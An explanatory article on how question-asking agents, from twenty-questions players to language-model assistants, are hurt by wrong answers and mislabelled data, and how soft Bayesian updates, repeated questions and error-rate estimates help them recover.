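# How question-asking agents recover from wrong answers and mislabelled data

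## How question-asking agents work and how answers go wrong

A question-asking agent is a person or program that finds something out by asking a series of questions, choosing each one based on the answers so far. The simplest case is the parlour game of twenty questions, played since at least the 1780s, in which one player thinks of something and the others try to identify it by asking yes/no questions. In Akinator, a video game by the French company Elokence, a computer does the guessing. A doctor taking a patient's history works similarly to identify an illness, as does a travel assistant that asks about dates, times and budget before proposing a flight. Some machine-learning systems also ask questions, by selecting the examples that a person should label next. The question is then "what is this a picture of?" and the answer is a label.

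Some of the answers will be wrong. A player might misremember a film, a patient might take "any allergies?" to mean only food allergies, or an assistant might get a departure time wrong. Each error can affect later questions, because they depend on the earlier answers. Morosini, Sun and Perakis point out in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) that in medicine, an early misinterpretation can shift a diagnosis towards the wrong illness, steer the questions that follow and delay the right answer.

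### The loop

The agent starts with a set of possibilities, the candidate set, and tries to find the true one, the target. It also holds a belief, which here means a probability for each candidate. It asks a question, updates its belief based on the answer, and then either asks another question or stops and names a candidate.

Question-asking agents differ in when they stop asking and guess. Akinator guesses once the answers have left one likely option. In *GuessWhat?!* (De Vries, Pietquin and colleagues, 2016), one player, the oracle, knows which object in a photograph is the target, and the other asks yes/no questions until ready to guess, with a small penalty for each question. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) fixes the number of questions in advance. One language model plays both parts. As questioner it receives N paragraphs from Wikipedia, and as answerer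 it receives only the target paragraph. The questioner gets exactly log₂ N questions, which is the number of times one can halve N before reaching 1.

Most of what follows uses one small example, in which an agent has to find a number from 1 to 16. All 16 are equally likely, and the target is 11. The agent asks whether the number is above 8 (yes, which leaves 9 to 16), above 12 (no, 9 to 12), above 10 (yes, 11 or 12) and above 11 (no, which leaves only 11). Four questions are always enough because each one halves the number of candidates, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. Lecture slides from the University of Liège describe the same game with 64 numbers and six questions. Each answer gives one binary digit of the number, so yes, no, yes, no, yes, no becomes 101010, or 42.

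### What one wrong answer does

The agent in the example used hard elimination, which means it permanently removed every candidate that contradicted an answer. No method is faster when every answer is true. Suppose exactly one of the four answers is wrong and the answerer answers every other question truthfully.

| Wrong answer | Candidates left after each of the four answers | Final guess |
|---|---|---|
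| None | 9–16, 9–12, 11–12, 11 | 11 |
| First | 1–8, 5–8, 7–8, 8 | 8 |
| Second | 9–16, 13–16, 13–14, 13 | 13 |
| Third | 9–16, 9–12, 9–10, 10 | 10 |
| Fourth | 9–16, 9–12, 11–12, 12 | 12 |

Any single error loses the game because it removes the target from the set of candidates. The agent keeps asking sensible questions, but true answers to them cannot bring the target back. The wrong guesses are all close to 11 only because the questions were about size. If the agent were trying to identify an illness or a flight, its final guess may be nothing like the target.

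The later answers don't look strange either. Four yes/no answers can form 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and each pattern matches exactly one candidate, so some number always fits the answers. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a set of tests for language models that includes twenty questions, describes two cases in which an answer contradicts earlier ones: the answerer says "yes" to a property that no remaining candidate has, or "no" to a property that all of them share. Neither can happen when a question splits the remaining candidates, because at least one candidate fits each possible answer. An agent that asks only efficient questions, which always split the candidates, therefore never gets an answer that reveals an error.

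To expose the error, the agent has to ask a question whose answer it thinks it already knows. In the row where the second answer was wrong, a fifth question, "Is it 13?", would get the reply "no" and leave no candidates. The agent would then know that an answer was wrong, but not which one. De Vries and colleagues suspect that people playing their game ask an extra question or two to confirm the object in case the oracle has made a mistake. An agent with only four questions for 16 candidates has none left for this check.

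Potash reports a pilot game that shows how such a failure unfolds. The questioner had five questions to find the target among 32 paragraphs, and the target was about Vocento, a Spanish media group. The questioner asked whether the subject was associated with the United States, and the answerer correctly said no. It then asked about Europe, and the answerer wrongly said no again. The answerer also said no to the last three questions, which were about Asia or Oceania, species and individual people. The only paragraph that fit all five answers was about a ship called *Sea Shepherd II*. The wrong answer about Europe was not exactly a blunder, because the answerer's instructions at that stage told it to go by the document alone, and the document did not state that Spain is in Europe.

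### Belief, Bayes' rule and bits

Hard elimination is a special case of a more general way of handling evidence, which uses probabilities to express how strongly an agent believes something. An agent that knows only that the target is one of 16 equally likely numbers gives each a probability of 1/16. Its belief that the target is from 9 to 12 is the sum of those four numbers' probabilities, 4/16 or 25%.

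Bayes' rule tells the agent how to change these figures when an answer arrives. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B,

P(candidate | answer) = P(answer | candidate) × P(candidate) / P(answer).

An agent might ask "Is it above 8?" and receive the reply "yes". If the target were 11, a truthful answerer would certainly say yes, so the first factor is 1. Before the reply, 11 had a probability of 1/16 and a yes had a probability of 1/2, so the new belief in 11 is 1 × 1/16 ÷ 1/2 = 1/8. For the number 5, the first factor is 0, and so is the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the two steps as zeroing, in which the agent drops the possibilities that the evidence rules out, and rescaling, in which it scales up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1. Rescaling preserves the ratios among the remaining possibilities, so an agent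 that began by thinking 11 five times as likely as 12 would still think so after the yes.

The zero makes an error permanent, because every later update multiplies the old probability by something, and zero times anything is zero. *Information Theory for Intelligent People* (DeDeo, 2017) connects this with Cromwell's rule, which warns against giving any event a probability of exactly zero, since no evidence could then change the agent's mind. The error comes from the agent's value for P(answer | candidate), not from Bayes' rule. The agent learned that the answerer said "yes", but treated this as if it had learned that the number was above 8. An agent that allows for mistakes uses a small number instead of zero, which makes the change a soft update.

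Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief, in bits. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each candidate and the sum runs over all of them. For 16 equally likely numbers, H is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, which matches the four questions. DeDeo gives an example with unequal odds, in which a player thinks of a car half the time, a bird a quarter of the time and a tree a quarter of the time. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The best plan is to ask about the car first and then, if necessary, the bird. This takes one question half the time and two otherwise, for an average of 1.5.

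Information gain is the expected fall in entropy from asking a question. "Is it above 8?" takes the agent from 4 bits to 3 whatever the answer, and this gain of 1 bit is the most any yes/no question can achieve. Opening with "Is it 11?" ends the game one time in 16, but otherwise leaves 15 candidates, or about 3.91 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 15/16 × 3.91, or about 3.66 bits, so the gain is only 0.34 bits. In Potash's game, the number of questions exactly matches the bits required, so a questioner cannot make up that loss later.

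Entropy doesn't measure whether the agent is right. The agent finishes with 0 bits of uncertainty in every row of the table above, including the four that end in a wrong guess.

### Where the errors come from

The simplest source of wrong answers is an answerer who is mistaken, such as a player who wrongly believes that an actor is dead or a patient who has forgotten an operation. An answerer may also lie. A patient may understate how much he drinks, for example. The rules of twenty questions forbid lying, but mathematicians have studied versions of the game that allow a limited number of lies.

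Sometimes an answer goes wrong because of the question. In the old "animal, vegetable or mineral" form of the game, a wooden table counts as a vegetable, but a newcomer might answer differently. De Vries and colleagues gave their oracle a third reply, "not applicable", for questions such as "Is he wearing glasses?" when the face is hidden. This avoids a false yes or no but gives the questioner little information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) includes a game of twenty questions in which a language model received repeated "pass" replies about the object's material and origin, and its search lost direction.

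A subtler fault occurs when a question relies on information the answerer can't see. One of Potash's questioners asked whether the subject was "primarily associated with Spain rather than Italy". It mentioned Italy only because another candidate was Italian. The answerer had just one document, about something Spanish, so it couldn't tell why Italy was mentioned, and it replied no.

Another kind of error is misinterpretation, in which the agent draws the wrong conclusion from a true answer. Morosini and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that asks what departure time would suit, receives the reply "Not before 6 p.m.", and keeps only the flights that leave before six. They distinguish the constraint the user intended from the constraint the assistant applied. A flight stays in the candidate set only if it satisfies every applied constraint, so a single reversed constraint removes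 the flight the user wants, and any flight the assistant then proposes will be wrong. When the user rejects that flight, the assistant learns that it has failed but not which answer it misread. However, the conversation still contains the user's correct answer, so the assistant can go back to it, whereas an agent with a mistaken answerer has no correct answer to revisit.

An agent can also read an answer correctly and then fail to use it. In another game from *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, the answers pointed to a bear-like animal, but the model did not retain that fact.

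The remaining source of error is the data that trained the agent. Akinator learns from the people who have played it. Suppose many of them had told it that a whale is a fish. A new player thinking of a whale would truthfully answer no to "Is it a fish?", and the program would then treat a whale as less likely. The question was clear, the answer was true and the program interpreted it correctly, but its record of which candidates fit the answer was wrong. Machine learning researchers call such wrong labels "label noise".

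### Why the pattern of errors matters

These sources of error look alike to the agent, since each leaves the target excluded or less probable than it should be. The right response depends on how errors behave when the agent asks again. Gu, Li and Xu, in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025), name three models that theorists use, corresponding to independent, persistent and adversarial errors.

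An independent error occurs at random each time a question is answered, like a slip of the finger on a touchscreen, so an agent can reduce its effect by repeating the question. Suppose the error rate, the probability that a given answer is wrong, is 10%. If the agent asks the same question three times and takes the majority answer, it is wrong only when at least two of the three answers are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. More repeats lower it further. Gu and colleagues note that an agent learning n separate yes/no facts can get all of them right, with high probability, by repeating each question a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of n. The method works for any fixed error rate below one half, the point at which answers are no more informative than coin tosses.

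Repeating a question does not correct a persistent error. A player who thinks that a whale is a fish will say so all three times, so the error rate after a majority vote is still 10%. The agent needs to ask a different question that bears on the same fact ("Does it breathe air?"), ask a different person, or consult a document. Even that may not help if the second source shares the first one's mistake.

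Adversarial errors fall wherever they do the most harm, rather than at random. The only limit is on their number or their proportion of the answers. Knowing the average error rate therefore helps the agent little, and it needs a plan that works for every permitted placement of the errors.

The source of an error does not reliably determine its pattern. A tired patient may give a wrong answer once and a right one a minute later, while a confused patient gives the same wrong answer every time. A lie may be strategic or habitual. A faulty training record causes persistent errors because it affects every game in which that candidate is the target, however truthful the player. The agent usually has to assume a pattern before it can decide how much weight to give an answer. Suppose it asks the same yes/no question twice, with an error rate of 10%. The chance that both replies are wrong is 1 in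 100 if errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if they are persistent, because the second reply then adds no information.

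## Measuring how often answers are wrong

An agent that allows for wrong answers needs an estimate of the error rate, because the rate determines how much one answer against a candidate should lower that candidate's probability. A designer can estimate the rate in advance by asking questions with known answers, having someone else judge the answers, looking for contradictions, or asking the same question twice.

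### Known answers

The most direct method is to tell people what the target is, question them about it and count the wrong replies. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, did this with online shopping. Each participant read an Amazon product description. The description then disappeared, and a program asked whether various features were relevant to the product. *Learning to Ask* (2024) and *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) report similar studies. In all three, an answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the product information.

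| Study | Correct | Not sure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 53 people | 73.1% | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Zou and colleagues, another 48 people | 78.3% | 9.5% | 12.2% |
| *Learning to Ask*, 26 people | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems*, 21 people | 95% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

The error rates differ more than tenfold for much the same task, so a designer can't safely borrow a figure from another system. Simulated users are a poor substitute for people when measuring these rates. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test for software assistants in which a language model plays the user, only 4 of 312 replies (1.3%) were wrong.

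An average error rate also doesn't show how much questions differ. Zou and colleagues found that a small group of questions almost always received wrong answers. Repeating one of them would not help, but an agent that knew about the problem could drop the question, or even read "yes" as "no". Error rates varied less between people, and errors were about as common late in a conversation as early on. Response time was of little use for spotting errors, since wrong answers took 7.1 seconds on average and right ones 6.6.

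### Judges and contradictions

If nobody knows the answers in advance, a judge can check them afterwards, but the judge should not be the answerer. Potash used three language models to judge answers in the log₂ N game, and two of them were lenient with their own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol found wrong answers in 7 of its own games, whereas the other judges found them in 15 and 11 of those games. Potash therefore ignored each model's verdicts on its own answers. Any two judges agreed on about 98% of answers, but Potash doesn't take this as proof that they were right, because similar models may make the same mistakes. According to *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), most earlier methods of inferring accuracy without known answers had the same weakness, because they relied on strong assumptions such as independent errors.

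Checking only the cases in which judges disagree misses errors in the cases where they agree. *SynthAVE* (2026) examines machine-made labels for online shopping. The judges disputed 11.1% of the labels, and 66.8% of those were wrong, which amounts to 7.4% of all labels. Experts then audited 400 of the undisputed labels and estimated that 2.37% of the undisputed group were wrong too. The estimated error rate across all labels is therefore 0.111 × 66.8% + 0.889 × 2.37%, or 9.5%.

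Contradictions within a dialogue also reveal errors. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* includes a version of twenty questions in which a program asks and a language model answers. The program sometimes asks a question that earlier replies have already settled, and the model loses at once if it contradicts them.

A designer can estimate the error rate from how often answers contradict each other. In the game with 16 numbers, one number is left after four answers, and the agent asks "Is it this one?" A "no" contradicts the earlier answers. Suppose each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The first four are all right with probability 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. The fifth reply is "no" if an earlier answer was wrong and this one is true (0.344 × 0.9), or if the earlier answers were right and this one is wrong (0.656 × 0.1), which gives a total of 37.5%. A designer who sees contradictions in 37.5% of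 games can therefore work backwards to an error rate of 10%. This method misses errors that are consistent with each other, such as those of a player who has confused two animals and answers every question about the wrong one.

### Asking twice

Asking the same question twice requires neither known answers nor a judge. Suppose each answer to a yes/no question is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Two answers agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are wrong, which has probability p². Therefore

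agreement = (1 − p)² + p² = 1 − 2p(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = ½ × (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)).

If the answers agree 82% of the time, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8 and p is 10%. The equation has another solution, 90%, which the designer can discard if answers are usually right. The estimate is rough unless there are many repeats. With 100 repeated questions, 82% agreement is consistent with error rates from about 5% to 15%. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 8.5% to 11.5%.

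Survey statisticians have used this idea for decades, interviewing some people again and counting the answers that change. Biemer's *Simple Response Variance* (2004) traces the theory to a 1964 paper by Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker, who applied it at the US Census Bureau. In the 2010 census, excluding Puerto Rico, the share of answers that changed ranged from 1.0% for sex to 6.0% for race, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). When errors are rare and independent, the error rate is about half the share that changed, so these figures suggest rates of roughly 0.5% and 3%.

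The calculation above treats a false "yes" and a false "no" as equally likely. Biemer gives a more general version. If π is the share of questions whose true answer is yes, θ the chance of a false "no" and φ the chance of a false "yes", then

disagreement = 2 × [πθ(1 − θ) + (1 − π)φ(1 − φ)].

An answerer might never give a false "yes" but give a false "no" to 20% of questions whose true answer is yes. If the true answer is yes for half the questions, the overall error rate is 10% and the disagreement is 16%. Applying the simpler formula to that disagreement would give an error rate of 8.8%, which is close, but the designer would not learn that every error was a false "no".

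Persistent errors are a bigger problem. If every error is persistent, the two answers always agree and the estimated error rate is zero. The estimate is also too low when only some errors are persistent. Suppose an answerer is always wrong about 5% of the questions and makes enough independent errors on the rest to bring the total to 10%. The answers then agree 90.5% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of only 5%. Biemer explains that people may repeat an error in a survey because they remember their first answer or because they misunderstand the question in the same way both times.

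A delay and a change of order make it harder to repeat an answer from memory. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both when people rated the similarity of pairs of texts. It also included pairs of identical texts, for which the right rating was obvious. When a pair returned later in reverse order, ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. Different people still disagreed considerably about similarity of meaning, with an agreement score of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One person's answers can therefore be very stable and still differ from other people's. Few researchers run the repeat test. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 language-processing papers reported it.

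Language models often repeat their mistakes as well. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats, in the same or different words, in all 15 further attempts. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked models each question eight times. Two of the models could answer with or without written reasoning. In all ten comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On a set of four-option science questions, the larger model's wrong answers matched 74% of the time with reasoning and 61% without. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

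In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes. A designer should therefore treat the error rate found by asking twice as a lower estimate, and also ask some questions with known answers.

### How small failure rates add up

Even a low error rate matters when one wrong answer can ruin a long sequence of questions. Potash had each of six language models play both parts of the log₂ N game 68 times, with between 4 and 1,024 paragraphs. The questioner could not revisit an answer.

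| Model | Games won | Games with a wrong answer | "Yes" to the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 56 (82%) | 7.7 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55 (81%) | 5.0 | 41% |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 (75%) | 2.5 | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 (72%) | 13.0 | 49% |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 (66%) | 9.7 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 (41%) | 32.7 | 22% |

The third column averages the judges' verdicts, excluding each model's verdicts on itself. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and the rest is clear, but most differences among the other five are small enough to be chance. Potash used only one set of paragraphs at each size, with at most eight targets, so the results for individual sizes are less certain.

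Potash pooled the five stronger models to see how success changed with length. They won 19 of 20 games with 4 paragraphs, which take two questions, and 22 of 40 with 1,024 paragraphs, which take ten. If every round succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of winning is p multiplied by itself once for each round, or

p^(log₂ N).

Potash's estimate of p is 0.928, which on its own gives a 47% chance of success after ten rounds and 2.4% after fifty. The 47% is lower than the 55% the models achieved because Potash's fitted curve also multiplies every value by a constant of about 1.17, which takes the curve slightly above 100% for the shortest games. Fitting the same win rates without the constant gives a p of about 0.95, which implies 59% after ten rounds and 7% after fifty. No game lasted fifty rounds, but both estimates suggest that an agent with no way to correct errors would nearly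 always fail at that length.

The formula assumes that failures in different rounds are independent. Potash did not test this assumption and notes that an early error could make later ones more or less likely. Potash found that rounds were about as reliable in long games as in short ones. The estimated chance that a question separated the target from its competitors was 97.4% with 16 paragraphs and 96.8% with 1,024, and the rate of wrong answers was flat across the ten rounds of the longest games. But a steady rate does not establish independence, because errors could still cluster in a few difficult games. Agents would then win more long games than the formula predicts.

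The figure p also combines two kinds of failure. In some lost games, the answerer gave a wrong answer about the target. In others, every answer was true, but the questions never separated the target from another paragraph, so the questioner had to guess between them. The judges could tell these apart by checking the answers against only the target and the paragraph the questioner chose. Averaged across judges, wrong answers accounted for 51% of losses and questions that failed to separate the paragraphs for 46%. In the remaining 3%, the questioner chose a paragraph that its own evidence ruled out.

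Among the five stronger models, poor separation caused 52 of 84 losses and wrong answers caused 30. So 1 − p, about 7%, overstates their rate of wrong answers, which was between 0 and 3.5% per round. Asking again might correct some wrong answers, but an agent that has failed to separate two candidates needs a different question.

Claude Opus 5 had the opposite problem, with wrong answers behind 32 of its 40 losses. The three judges agreed that 34 of its answers were wrong, and 32 of those were a false "no". In seven games it said that a person was not an individual human being. Potash's instructions told the answerer not to fall back on "no" when uncertain. Potash had refined them in pilot games with this model alone, which should have helped it if anything. An agent questioning an answerer like this needs separate error rates for "yes" and "no", and should trust a "yes" more.

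Wrong answers were weakly associated with fewer "yes" replies afterwards. Across all six models, 35% of replies were "yes" up to the first error and 23% after it, because the questioner was then asking about features of other paragraphs. But the share of "yes" replies rose in two of the models, and an unusual run of "no" replies in one short game could easily be chance.

### The mistakes people make in a guessing game

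The picture-guessing game by de Vries and colleagues is an older source of data on human errors. Of its 155,280 dialogues, 8.4% ended with the wrong object. In *Pointing out Human Answer Mistakes in a Goal-Oriented Visual Dialogue* (2023), Oshima, Shinagawa and colleagues drew 2,300 of these failures at random and kept 365 after filtering out noisy examples with small targets. They identified 431 wrong answers in these dialogues.

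Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often people answer wrongly in general. Of the 431 mistakes, 231 came in the last turn, but Oshima and colleagues point out that players may notice an earlier mistake and go on to win, which keeps the dialogue out of the sample. This selection may partly explain the finding that errors become more common towards the end.

People also made more mistakes when answering questions about position ("On the right side half?"), colour, action and size than about what an object was or what it was made of. Oshima and colleagues suggest that a question such as "Is it a banana?" is easy because people can understand it from one word, whereas they need the whole sentence to understand questions about position and action.

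They then trained a small neural network to flag wrong answers. They measured its performance with the F-score, which combines the share of mistakes it caught with the share of its warnings that were right, and has a maximum of 1. The basic network scored 0.81 on pictures from its training data but only 0.48 on new ones. Giving it the question type as an input raised the score on new pictures to 0.53. This version caught 64% of the mistakes, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms. OpenFlamingo, a general model for images and text, scored at most 0.38 without special training.

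Even these scores overstate how well a questioner could detect errors during a game. The network checked answers using a cropped picture of the target and the target's position. A questioner doesn't have that information until the game is over.

### Testing recovery

A designer can test whether an agent recovers from wrong answers by adding them deliberately. The agent first plays a set of games with truthful answers. It then replays the games with the same targets while a program reverses each answer with a fixed probability, such as 5%, 10% or 20%. The designer compares both how often the agent succeeds and how many questions it needs, because an agent can often improve its success rate by asking more questions.

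These random reversals are independent errors. The program produces persistent errors by storing each false answer and returning it whenever the agent repeats the question. It produces adversarial errors by trying every permitted placement and taking the worst result. The table compares two agents playing the game with 16 numbers. One asks each of the four questions once, and the other repeats each question until two replies agree.

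| Errors added | Ask once | Repeat until two replies agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% success, 4 questions | 100% success, 8 questions |
| 10%, independent | 66% success, 4 questions | 89% success, 8.7 questions on average |
| 10%, persistent | 66% success, 4 questions | 66% success, 8 questions |
| One error, placed anywhere | 0% success, 4 questions | 100% success, 9 questions |

A test with only independent errors would make repetition look useful in general.

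To test recovery, the program has to add errors during the conversation, so that the agent receives the false answer and chooses its next question accordingly. Oshima and colleagues reversed answers in about 131,000 finished dialogues to create extra training data, and this raised their network's score on new pictures from 0.37 to 0.48. But the edited conversations did not make sense. In one, the answerer says the object is food, and the next question is whether it is a plate, because the original player had heard "no".

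Another useful test adds errors that the agent was not built to expect. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested an assistant that plans its questions by simulating the user's replies. At each turn, the user had a 20% chance of giving an unhelpful reply, such as "I don't remember exactly", which the simulation did not allow for. The main findings held, and a further test used rates from 30% to 90%. These replies withheld information but did not mislead, so the results provide little evidence about recovery from false answers.

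Zou and colleagues made a similar comparison with natural errors. For one group of people, the program corrected every wrong answer before using it. For the other, it used the answers as given, 12.2% of which were wrong. With the errors left in, the average number of questions rose from 11.4 to 21. The share of people who stopped because they had found the product fell from 77% to 38%, and the share who stopped because they were tired rose from 14% to 34%. The groups contained different people, so errors may not account for the whole difference. But the result shows that extra questions have a practical limit, because people give up.

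When a language model plays the user, the designer also has to check for errors that nobody added deliberately. *ARGUS* (2026) found that simulated users often broke their instructions in conversations that still ended in success, with a false positive rate of up to 64.7%. In these conversations, the agent may appear to have recovered when the user took a shortcut. Potash likewise counted five to nine games, depending on the judge, that a model won despite a wrong answer.

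Simulated users can also make the test too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered information and cooperated even when the agent made mistakes. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined 45 failed customer-service conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users. The user was the main source of failure in 62% of the conversations with real people and 40% of those with simulated users. A designer therefore needs some measurements from real people to set realistic rates for added errors.

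## Updating beliefs so that a wrong answer can be outweighed

An agent with an estimate of the error rate can use it to make soft updates, which lower the probability of a candidate that contradicts an answer but keep it in the candidate set. Later answers can raise its probability again.

### The soft update

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability e, and the agent asks "Is it above 8?" and hears "yes". If the target is 11, the answerer says yes unless there is an error, so P(yes | 11) = 1 − e. If the target is 5, the answerer says yes only by mistake, so P(yes | 5) = e. Bayes' rule then gives

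new probability = old probability × (1 − e) / S, if the candidate agrees with the answer,

new probability = old probability × e / S, if the candidate contradicts it,

where S is the sum of these products over all the candidates. With e = 0 the rule is hard elimination. With e = ½ both factors are equal and the answer changes nothing.

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to a version of Battleship in which one player asks yes/no questions about ships hidden on a grid and another, who can see the ships, answers. They set e to 0.1 after measuring how accurately the answering model, GPT-5, replied to a separate set of questions. A grid allows too many layouts to list, so their program reweighted a random sample of them.

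The rule is easier to follow in terms of odds. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 90% is the same as 9 to 1. A "yes" to "Is it above 8?" multiplies the first probability by 1 − e and the second by e, which multiplies the odds by (1 − e)/e. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after a yes = old log-odds + log₂((1 − e)/e),

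log-odds after a no = old log-odds − log₂((1 − e)/e).

At an error rate of 10%, each answer shifts the log-odds by log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. A false "yes" adds 3.17 bits, and a true "no" to the same question subtracts 3.17, returning the log-odds to their starting value. The total shift depends only on how many more times the agent has heard one answer than the other, regardless of order.

| Error rate | Weight of one answer, in bits | Belief after one answer, starting from 50% | Lead needed to reach 99% |
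|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.63 | 99% | 1 answer |
| 5% | 4.25 | 95% | 2 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 90% | 3 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 80% | 4 |
| 30% | 1.22 | 70% | 6 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 60% | 12 |

When an answerer's "yes" and "no" have different error rates, as Claude Opus 5's do in Potash's game, the two replies have different weights. If θ is again the chance of a false "no" and φ the chance of a false "yes", a "yes" adds log₂((1 − θ)/φ) and a "no" subtracts log₂((1 − φ)/θ). With θ at 20% and φ at 1%, a "yes" adds 6.3 bits and a "no" subtracts only 2.3, so one "yes" outweighs two "no" replies.

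### Recovering the target among 16 candidates

In the game with 16 numbers, an agent that uses soft updates never rules a number out, so it does best with questions that each divide all 16. It can ask whether the number is above 8, whether it is in the upper half of its block of eight (5–8 or 13–16), whether it is in the upper half of its block of four, and whether it is even. For the target, 11, the true answers are yes, no, yes, no.

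Suppose the error rate is 10% and the second answer comes back as a false "yes". The four answers now fit 15. Its probability is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. The target contradicts one answer, so it has 0.9³ × 0.1, or 7.3%, as do 7, 13 and 16. The other eleven numbers share the remaining 5.2%. (The original questions, such as "Is it above 12?", would give slightly different figures, with 13 leading at 59.6% and 11 at 6.6%.)

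| Answers received | Belief in 15 | Belief in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Four, the second one false | 65.6% | 7.3% |
| The second question again, answered truly | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| The second question a third time, answered truly | 7.3% | 65.6% |

One true answer cancels the false one and ties the two numbers, and another puts 11 exactly where 15 had been.

The table slightly overstates the agent's performance because it assumes that the agent picks the right question to repeat. Nothing in the first four answers suggests that the second is wrong. If the agent repeats all four questions and gets a correct answer each time, 11 and 15 tie at 48.2%. Another correct answer to the second question raises 11 to 86.7%, after nine questions in all. Repeating only the second question could never raise 11 above 72.9%, or 0.9³, because the other three facts would still rest on one answer each.

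### Hard and soft updates in actual games

In *CA-BED*, Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of update in games between language models. They started from an earlier method, Uncertainty of Thoughts, in which a language model proposes questions, a program simulates the possible replies a few turns ahead, and each real reply eliminates the candidates that contradict it. They softened the update and left the rest of the method unchanged. The games were twenty questions, with 111 possible targets, and Detective Cases, a set of 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each.

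Their softening formula is

P′ = 0.7 × P + 0.3,

where P is the original probability of the answer given the candidate. A candidate that fits the answer has P = 1 and keeps its full weight. One that contradicts it has P = 0 and keeps 0.3 of its weight. The ratio of 0.3 to 1 is the same as e to 1 − e when e is 0.3/1.3, so the formula treats answers as if about 23% of them were wrong. That is more cautious than any of the error rates in the online shopping studies would require.

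| Method | Twenty questions: success | Average turns | Detective Cases: success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard elimination | 60.4% | 7.2 | 29% | 2.7 |
| Softened, stops at 80% belief | 90.1% | 12.8 | 33% | 5.3 |
| Softened, stops at 100% belief | 89.2% | 19.8 | 41% | 10.0 |
| CA-BED | 82.9% | 12.8 | 46% | 7.9 |

In twenty questions, softening the update raised success by 30 percentage points and added between five and six turns. The stopping threshold also had to change, because under soft updates every rival keeps some probability. No candidate reaches 100%, so an agent that waits for certainty uses up nearly all its turns. A threshold of 80% lets the agent stop, but one answer is not enough to decide between two equally likely candidates. If the answer contradicts one of them, the other rises only to 1/1.3, or 77%, and the agent has to ask another question.

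CA-BED itself asks a language model for graded probabilities, such as how likely a patient with a given illness is to report a fever. In twenty questions it scored 82.9%, compared with 90.1% for the simpler softened method, a gap small enough to be chance. With two other models asking the questions, CA-BED was ahead by 4 and 7 points. Most of the benefit in this game seems to come from not eliminating candidates, however the probabilities are obtained.

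The results for Detective Cases are less encouraging. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and softening with the 80% threshold raised success only from 29% to 33%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Arnould and colleagues conclude that yes/no divisions suit this game badly, because a suspect's statement rarely clears one person and incriminates another. But the same softened method reached 41% when it used all ten turns, so part of its shortfall against CA-BED came from stopping too soon. Arnould and colleagues did not plant errors in either game. Their results show that soft updates cope better with whatever ambiguous or mistaken replies a language model happens to give, but not how many such replies there were.

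### When the assumed error rate is wrong

If the agent assumes an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 20%, one answer takes it from 50% to 99% sure of something that has only an 80% chance of being true. In the game with 16 numbers, it would be 0.99⁴, or 96%, sure of its leading candidate after four answers, and it would probably stop there. It would be right in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of games.

Assuming the wrong error rate affects the agent's confidence more than its ranking of the candidates. If all candidates start out equally likely and the agent assumes the same error rate for every question, the candidate that contradicts the fewest answers always leads, as long as the assumed rate is below 50%. An agent that assumes too low a rate stops too early, and one that assumes too high a rate asks more questions than it needs. Asking extra questions usually does less harm than stopping early, until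 people lose patience.

The ranking suffers when some questions are much less reliable than others. Two answers with a 40% error rate together provide 1.17 bits of evidence, while one opposing answer with a 5% error rate provides 4.25 bits. An agent that applies the same average error rate to all three would side with the two less reliable answers.

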